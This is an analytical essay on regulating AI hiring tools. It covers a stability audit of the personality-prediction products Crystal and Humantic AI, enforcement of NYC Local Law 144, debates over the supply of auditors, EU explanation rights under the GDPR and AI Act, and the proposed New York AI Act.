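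In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested assumptions built into personality prediction products, such as the assumption that a score from a CV is comparable with one from a LinkedIn profile. They left aside whether personality predicts performance at work. They measured stability, which means that small changes in the input lead to small changes in the output. Stability is necessary for a valid test but does not guarantee one. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilos is stable but useless. If a scale reads 60 kilos for the same person with the light on and 80 with it off, at least one reading must be wrong.

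The team recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields at the university. Of these, 92 gave a LinkedIn profile, 89 a CV and 32 a Twitter account. The researchers made several versions of each CV, submitted them, and checked whether the students were ranked in the same order each time. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They took their thresholds from the psychometric literature, which sets a "bare minimum" of 0.90 and a desirable standard of 0.95 for tests used to make important decisions about individuals.

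The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the traits that each product scores.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| CV file format | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.177 to 0.712 |
| LinkedIn address added to the CV | Not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Same CV, about a month later | Identical scores | 0.962 to 0.998 |
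| Same person's LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

The file-format test compared PDF with plain text for Crystal, and PDF with Word for Humantic AI. In Crystal, two students' steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60 when their CVs were PDFs instead of plain text, and two other students' scores roughly halved.

Humantic AI's problems came partly from how it linked records. When a CV contained a LinkedIn address, the system appeared to score the LinkedIn profile instead. This makes its result in the second row look better, because 57 of the 84 CVs in that comparison mentioned LinkedIn. For the other 27 students, the correlations ranged from −0.310 to 0.297, so the two rankings were close to unrelated. The system also stored links between email addresses and profiles. When the researchers uploaded a page containing only an email address it had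 already processed, it returned the full personality profile. In one case, it linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of someone the student had listed as a reference. The opt-out form didn't seem to work. A decision label showing applicants where the information about them came from might have exposed some of these problems.

A bias audit could easily miss all of it. If men and women send PDFs equally often, a tool whose scores depend on file format can still have an impact ratio near 1.0.

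The study covered only a small group of similar students. Some of the Humantic AI comparisons used scores produced four months apart, so changes to the software may explain part of the difference. The last row of the table is the weakest evidence, because people update their profiles, and a system that reads profiles could reasonably change its scores in response. The researchers also didn't test the products' written descriptions of candidates or their "job fit" scores, and they had no data on who got hired, so they could not determine whether either product discriminated.

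Stoyanovich later cited this study to DCWP as evidence that "many" hiring tools are inconsistent and arbitrary. The study tested only two personality products, so it can't support that claim. It does support her narrower point that employers were paying for tools that failed a basic check, and that nothing the law required would have revealed the failure.

The results are also old. The team finished testing more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and both products may have changed completely since then. At a state hearing in January 2026, Stoyanovich argued that the discriminatory outcomes researchers had documented in older machine-learning systems were already appearing in research on generative AI. Her argument concerned bias, so the stability of the newer tools needs to be tested separately. The same method would be easy to use, since anyone with an account can submit one CV in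 two formats.

### What employers published

The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance*, the study in which students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking for the required documents. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

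The students found no audit online for about 95% of employers, but those employers were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit online might not use a covered tool. It may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which depends partly on how much weight its recruiters give the score. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different obligations. The employer may also have sent its notices by email, or put its audit somewhere the students didn't find. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are breaking the law.

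The sample was also unusual, since it consisted mostly of employers that recruit Cornell graduates. But Gerchick and colleagues also found few audit reports in their larger search. Over 18 months they found 44, covering 116 audits, from about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The published audits probably look better than those employers withheld. In the student study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, reports auditors saying that many and perhaps most tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a year of violations at $1,500 a day costs $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit that uses the published audit as evidence could cost far more.

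Gerchick and colleagues examined more audits and found less favourable results, with 53% of the audits containing at least one ratio below 0.8. Even that share may be too low, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. If all 40 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 45/140, or 32%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If they were all women whom it advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. When the researchers did this calculation for the published audits, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

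Readers may also learn very little from an audit about the employer that posts it. The rules allow auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. An employer that sets a much higher cut-off than the others could have quite different results.

### Who was checking

DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and it has received few. In June 2025 its commissioner told the council that the number was not significant, but gave no figure (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said the agency had no expertise in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the de Blasio administration had given it the law to enforce without new resources.

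A low number of complaints isn't reassuring, because applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, and the state comptroller found that the complaint system barely worked. In an audit published in December 2025 and covering July 2023 to June 2025, the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that most of the comptroller's test calls to 311, the city's helpline, never reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

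The comptroller also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found almost no problems, but the comptroller identified 17 potential violations in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published audits, so the review didn't cover the much larger group that had published nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though they also criticize the quality of audits.

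DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions for complaints and closer review of audits. It refused the two changes most likely to show whether it was right about compliance, which were investigating why complaints were so rare and setting up a process to find violations without relying on complaints.

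### Are there enough auditors?

Industry groups argue that auditing isn't mature enough to make compulsory. At the January 2026 hearing on a state bill that would require audits of high-risk systems, Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC said that there is no robust supply of qualified AI auditors. He warned that without agreed standards, companies would feel pressure to pick auditors who give favourable results. Meghan Pensyl of BSA said that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that she would prefer companies to assess their own systems. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM) said that personnel departments can't audit these tools themselves. He also said that ambiguity in Local Law 144 led some employers to do more than it required and others to put off using the tools, according to the New York State Senate.

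The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, notes that there is no consensus on what makes an auditor independent, and that auditors struggle to get the data they need. The rules require auditors to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. But Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54% of published audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

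Danny Manimbo of the audit firm Schellman told the hearing that an international standard, ISO 42001, already exists. Published in 2023, it sets out how an organization should manage its AI systems. Manimbo, whose firm sells ISO 42001 certification, put the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 in the first year. The standard covers a company's governance but does not regulate what its systems produce, so a vendor could have clear lines of responsibility and regular risk reviews and still sell a hiring tool that performs no better than chance.

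Stoyanovich's call for uniform public criteria dates from 2020 and was not a response to these witnesses, but it addresses the problem Spyropoulos described. If every auditor has to run the same published tests, a company gains less by looking for a lenient auditor. The lack of standards is therefore a reason to write some. It is a poor argument for Pensyl's alternative, self-assessment, because without a common standard a company can choose its own tests.

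At the hearing, Stoyanovich said that people can test whether a system works without understanding how it works internally, as they can with a drug. This holds for stability: the NYU team tested both products by spending about $3,000 on subscriptions and contributing a good deal of expertise that a commercial auditor would charge for. But to test effectiveness, an auditor would also need the employer's records of who did well in the job, and probably some way of learning about the applicants the employer turned away.

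Spyropoulos suggested that the state attorney general instead run "fair AI testing", modelled on the secret shoppers who check landlords for discrimination. His proposal is close to what the NYU team did. Testers could send matched CVs through a hiring tool without the vendor's help, changing the applicant's apparent age or sex in one pair and only the file format in the next.

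## Why and how to regulate: the United States and the European Union

Spyropoulos offered his secret shoppers as an alternative to a new law, because he thought New York's discrimination laws already covered biased software. Stoyanovich made her case for a new law in her November 2020 testimony on the hiring bill, beginning with evidence of harm. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created fictitious web users who differed only in stated gender. Google showed the men ads for a coaching service for high-paying executive jobs 1,852 times, and the women 318 times. Amazon built a CV screening tool that penalized the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and could not fix it despite having enormous resources.

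The advertising example supports regulation in general better than it supports Local Law 144. Under DCWP's rules, a candidate is someone who has applied for a specific job, so the law doesn't help a woman who never saw the advertisement.

### The case for regulation

Stoyanovich starts from the claim that algorithmic systems are engineered artifacts. They have no common sense or empathy, and she calls it "magical thinking" to suppose that they can act as agents or answer for what they do. One objection is that engineers don't fully specify a model that learns from data in advance, the way they specify a bridge. Her denial that these systems are agents is also more debatable than it was in 2020, because some software now carries out long tasks with little supervision. But her argument depends only on the narrower claim that the systems can't be held accountable. Nobody can fine a CV-screening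 program or make it compensate an applicant, and its vendor still sells it for a stated purpose that an auditor can test it against.

Her comparison of hiring software with medicines and bridges is easier to attack. Unlike a town without a bridge, an employer without a screening tool has an alternative, its recruiters, whose judgment nobody audits. According to a commentary from the Manhattan Institute, some companies decided the legal risk wasn't worth it and gave up hiring algorithms that produced more meritocratic results than human judgment. Stoyanovich had already warned the council against taking such claims from vendors on faith.

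One reply is that an audit could compare a tool's choices with those of recruiters, as medical trials often compare a new drug with the existing treatment. A company whose algorithm really did better should already have some of the evidence. The objection is still partly right, though, because an employer may drop a good tool if proving its worth costs more than the tool saves.

Stoyanovich then argues that people, "all of us collectively", are responsible for how these systems work. On this view, the algorithm can't be blamed, but a rejected applicant has nobody in particular to hold responsible. At the January 2026 hearing, Chris Gilrein of TechNet complained that the proposed New York AI Act didn't make clear when liability passes from the company that builds a system to the one that uses it. The May 2026 version still makes "the covered deployer or covered developer" legally responsible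 for the accuracy of decisions, without specifying which.

Her last premise is that the goals of these systems often conflict, and that neither data nor algorithms can settle the conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A perfect tool advances those 90 people, so women advance at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5. To advance 45 of each, the employer must turn away 15 qualified men and accept 15 unqualified women. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich point to mathematical proofs that different notions of fairness can't all hold at once, and they doubt that people will ever agree on a single definition.

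It doesn't follow that the public must choose between them. Drug regulators decide how much risk is acceptable without a referendum, and a public vote might produce a standard that favours the majority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises the deeper problem that AI systems may shape people's preferences so thoroughly that regulators can't identify what the public independently wants. This is more serious for social media feeds than for CV screening, because most people have views about fair hiring that didn't come from a screening tool.

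Stoyanovich also rejected the objection that the city had too little money during the pandemic to oversee hiring tools, and offered the help of academics. DCWP later had to enforce the law without new resources, which supports the objection more than her answer.

### Public participation

Because an ill-informed public can't decide much, Stoyanovich asked the city in 2020 to pay for public education. Her center was already running sessions with the Queens Public Library, called "Uncovering Hidden Decisions: AI in Hiring", where it gave job seekers practical advice, told them about the bill and asked for their views on its audits and disclosures. By 2023 she wanted DCWP to involve job seekers in designing the disclosures.

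She made the argument more broadly in October 2025 on Marc Lesser's education podcast No Such Thing, in the episode *Greedy Algorithms, Public Goods* (Lesser, 2025). According to NYU Tandon's summary, which has the same title, she treats AI as a public question, not just a product, and wants schools, libraries and families to teach its responsible use as a civic skill. She said of deciding how such systems should operate, "That's not our choice. It's everybody's." She also helps lead the New York AI Exchange, a forum meant to bring educators, technologists, officials and other residents into that discussion.

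Job seekers are hard to involve because most are job seekers only until they find work, and they have no equivalent of the four industry groups whose panel lasted longest at the January 2026 hearing. Inviting comments on draft rules will mostly attract people whose employers pay them to comment. Paying a random sample of recent applicants to test a notice would produce better evidence.

At that hearing, Stoyanovich, who sat on the panel of academics and service providers, objected to the bill's use of the word "users" for people whom a system judges. According to the New York State Senate's summary, her point was that the word implies they chose to use the system. The May version calls them "covered subjects", which doesn't imply a choice.

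### A broad European law and a narrow local one

Abiteboul and Stoyanovich compared Local Law 49 with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable in May 2018. The GDPR covers the processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means" by both companies and public bodies. Local Law 49 covered only New York City agencies, but Abiteboul and Stoyanovich expected it to influence the companies that sell software to those agencies.

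The comparison makes New York City's law look stronger than it was. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich wrote that the law "requires fair and equitable treatment of individuals", when it created a task force to make recommendations. They also described consent as the basis for lawful processing under the GDPR, but it is only one of six possible bases, and a weak one in hiring because applicants can hardly refuse.

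Local Law 144 has no counterpart to the GDPR's rights to correct, erase and move personal data. If Ruth had applied for her payroll job in Paris and the software had missed her bookkeeping certificate, she could have demanded a correction. Erasure is harder to carry out because a company may hold copies in backups and derived data sets. Abiteboul and Stoyanovich also noted that researchers had barely studied how a deletion should affect models already trained on the data.

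### Laws that don't say how

By 2022, Stoyanovich's main complaint about regulation in both the United States and the European Union was that it was vague. In the "playbook" that introduced their stakeholder-first approach, Bell and colleagues argue that laws specify what transparency should achieve but not how technologists should build it. They cite a review of more than 80 sets of AI guidelines, 87% of which mentioned transparency. They give three reasons for the vagueness: one standard can't easily fit both self-driving cars and credit scores, technologists know far more than legislators, and there is no agreement on what transparency is for.

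Policymakers also write "redress" where technologists say "recourse". The terms don't mean quite the same thing, since a bank could give a borrower recourse by explaining how to qualify next year and still refuse to correct an error today.

The playbook's examples are more mixed than the contrast it draws between American free-market ideas and Europe's emphasis on citizens' voices. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, even when software makes the decision. France's Digital Republic Act of 2016 gives people a right to explanation, but only for public-sector decisions, a limit it shares with Local Law 49.

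Bell and colleagues present the right to explanation as part of the GDPR, quoting "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". That phrase comes from Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and Article 22 lets people contest some decisions made without human involvement. Lawyers argued for years about whether these provisions together gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions about them.

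The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company claiming a trade secret had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh secrecy against her right to an explanation. The playbook was therefore correct that such a right exists, although the court found it in Article 15 and not in the recital the playbook quoted.

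The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much different personal data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with €300 more in monthly income. Such an explanation resembles the advice on a decision label and can go out of date in the same way.

### Article 86 and the delay

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, adds a right that covers hiring more directly. Under Article 86, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk system for a clear explanation of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers partly automated decisions, so an employer can't avoid it by having a recruiter approve the software's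 choice.

The high-risk rules for hiring and similar uses were due to apply from August 2026. The EU Council gave final approval to amendments that June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that the rules were postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties themselves did not change. Article 86 is in a separate chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants will probably have to wait for it as well. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system took effect on schedule in August.

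Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU had only postponed the problem by extending the deadline. Given Stoyanovich's complaint of 2022, the extra months could instead be used to write down what an adequate explanation looks like.

| Law | Who must comply | What an individual gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
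| GDPR | Companies and public bodies | Correction, and an explanation of certain automated decisions | Enforceable since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Users of high-risk systems, public and private | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | High-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Notice of the tool and what it assesses | Enforced since 2023 |
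| New York AI Act, May 2026 version | Developers and private deployers | Notice, appeal and human review | Bill |

### Who should build the explanations?

Until laws become more specific, the playbook gives most of the work to practitioners, the engineers, designers and researchers who build the systems. It borrows the least-cost avoider principle from legal theory, which says the law should place a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Practitioners already have the skills and tools, so their cost is low, and the playbook calls the bare minimum "trivially easy" for most of them. It also cites studies in which transparent models were about as accurate as opaque ones.

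Suppose a vendor sells one screening tool to 200 employers. Documenting the factors the tool uses costs the vendor $20,000, while working them out from outside would cost each employer $3,000, or $600,000 in all. The vendor can provide this information more cheaply, but it doesn't know where each employer sets its cut-off or whether a bookkeeping certificate matters for the job. No single party can prepare Ruth's decision label cheaply, because each holds a different part of the information.

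An engineer who knows how to build an explanation also usually can't order the vendor to publish it. Bell and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that their institutions' structures often worked against responsible AI. They take this as a sign that practitioners already carry the burden, but it is a better argument for putting the duty on the company, which can give engineers time and permission. Bell and colleagues later presented reliance on practitioners mainly as a stopgap until concrete legislation passes, which is easier to defend.

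The playbook is also hard to reconcile with Stoyanovich's 2025 statement that technologists shouldn't decide how these systems operate. If they shouldn't, they also shouldn't decide alone what counts as a good explanation. Showing Ruth the three factors she can change, rather than the three that mattered most, favours helping her improve over giving her evidence for a complaint. Engineers can build either explanation, but other people should have a say in which one she gets.

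### Requests to Congress

In December 2023, Stoyanovich made her case to Congress in an opinion article in The Hill, *Three urgent AI red flags for Congress to address in 2024*. She asked Congress to require disclosure of AI use, beginning with federal agencies, and to make vendors explain their systems' goals and document that the systems work. She called New York City's hiring law a "laudable example, but incomplete".

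She also wanted disclosures that people could understand. When New York moved its middle school matching system online, it gave families their lottery numbers in hexadecimal, a base-16 notation that computer scientists use. Parents had to convert the number to learn that one beginning "4a" was about 29% of the way through the range, so most of them learned nothing useful from it.

Her second request was for an inquiry into AI's environmental impact, with the results used to inform taxation. In support, she claimed that computing for AI already produced more carbon emissions than the airline industry, which was almost certainly wrong. International Energy Agency estimates put emissions from all data centres and networks, most of them not running AI, well below those from aviation. She also wrote in the same passage that nobody had enough information to measure AI's emissions, which is a good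 reason to hold an inquiry but means she had little basis for the comparison.

Third, she asked for more federal money for independent research, education and training in responsible AI. She suggested funding it with a tax on high-impact AI, similar to a carbon tax. At the 2026 hearing, she similarly proposed that companies that profit from AI should help fund retraining and research "with no strings attached", in the words of the Senate's summary, and that the state should distribute the money so that donors can't set the agenda.

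Even without a general statute, federal agencies have adopted some of what Stoyanovich asked for. Sorelle Friedler told the hearing that both the Biden and Trump administrations had required impact assessments, human review, appeals and public information for AI that the government uses or buys. Those rules don't cover AI that private employers use.

### States and federal preemption

States have tried to fill the gap. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, but by the time of the New York hearing its legislature had postponed the start from February to June 2026. Gilrein told the senators that Colorado's law was so hard to implement because it divided duties between developers and deployers.

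The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Although an executive order can't repeal a state law, the threat of litigation can make state legislators hesitate to pass one.

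Industry witnesses at the hearing said that existing discrimination law was adequate and that the country needed a single national standard. Senator Michelle Hinchey told them that both could not be true, although they could be if the national standard only confirmed existing law. Such a standard would give applicants no new information about the software used to evaluate them. Kara Williams of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered the complaint about a "patchwork" of state rules by pointing out that companies already deal with fifty different sets of tax and zoning laws. OnLabor's *Europe Is Regulating AI Hiring* also concludes that states should lead because federal action may not be feasible.

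### The New York AI Act

Stoyanovich supported the state bill partly on economic grounds. She argued that concentrating duties on high-risk uses lets companies know where they need to be careful and leaves them freer elsewhere. She asked senators to preserve and strengthen the bill's notice and opt-out provisions, which she considered cheap for companies and valuable to the people affected.

The version discussed that day gave people a right to opt out or appeal, according to EPIC (2026). The bill had passed the Senate in June 2025, died in the Assembly a week before the hearing, and then returned to the Senate (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 1169*). The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *S. 1169--B*, drops the opt-out and replaces the five days' notice that Spyropoulos disliked with notice when a person first deals with the company.

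The remaining provisions are still stronger than Local Law 144. Within ten days, a company must tell a person that it used a high-risk system for a decision and explain how to appeal. She can submit information and get a review from a trained person who has the authority to change the result. The company has 45 days to respond and can extend that once by another 45. Ruth could therefore contest the missing certificate, though the job might be filled before she got an answer. These provisions don't require the company to tell her why the system rejected her, so she would have to guess that the certificate was the problem.

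As Stoyanovich demands, the bill requires audits to test whether tools work. Companies that use high-risk systems must have an auditor evaluate accuracy and reliability, but they can avoid this evaluation with a satisfactory audit under ISO 42001, the management standard. Very small companies may also use their own employees as auditors if an outside audit would cost more than 1% of the company's value. Danny Manimbo estimates a first-year cost of $20,000 to $50,000, which would put the cutoff at a company value of $2 million to $5 million.

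The attorney general would enforce most of the bill, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation for developers and $10,000 for deployers. The new text has no separate right for individuals to sue, but it adds algorithmic discrimination to the state's Human Rights Law, which already lets people sue over discrimination. The bill exempts state and local government altogether, the reverse of the gap in Local Law 49, so it would not help a homeless person with a VI-SPDAT score from a city agency.

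BillTrack50's *NY S01169* lists the bill's last action as delivery to the Assembly on 3 June 2026. The bill will lapse if the Assembly does not pass it by the end of the year, when the legislative session closes.

### Is a weak law better than none?

According to NYU Tandon's *A.I. hiring software faces a regulatory reckoning*, Stoyanovich called Local Law 144 a "big deal" when the council passed it, because no US government had tried to regulate automated hiring before. She kept to that view after DCWP narrowed the law, telling the New York Times in May 2023 that it was much better than having no law and that nobody learns how to regulate without trying.

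Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology and co-wrote the 2021 article about hiring technology with Stoyanovich, was harsher. She told the same newspaper that changes to a potentially landmark law had made it ineffective. DCWP's narrow definition left out software that only advises a manager. According to a later commentary in The Hill, the law could become a "dead letter" because the city had taken no enforcement action.

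AI Now objected to the whole approach, arguing in 2023 that relying on audits can strengthen the technology industry, which helps to define the tests, and distract from structural remedies such as banning some systems. Stoyanovich considers the video-interview tools she derided to the council ethically indefensible, yet Local Law 144 lets an employer use one after publishing an audit. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A ban is the better answer for video-interview tools too, and an audit may only make them look respectable.

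Stoyanovich's defence is better supported for ordinary screening software. Without the law, researchers would have had few published audits to criticize, and the comptroller would have had no enforcement record to examine. The state bill also corrects the fault Givens identified by covering systems "capable of altering the outcome" of a decision, even if a manager makes the final choice. But these lessons help applicants only when a legislature acts on them, and the city council kept its narrower definition while evidence against it accumulated.
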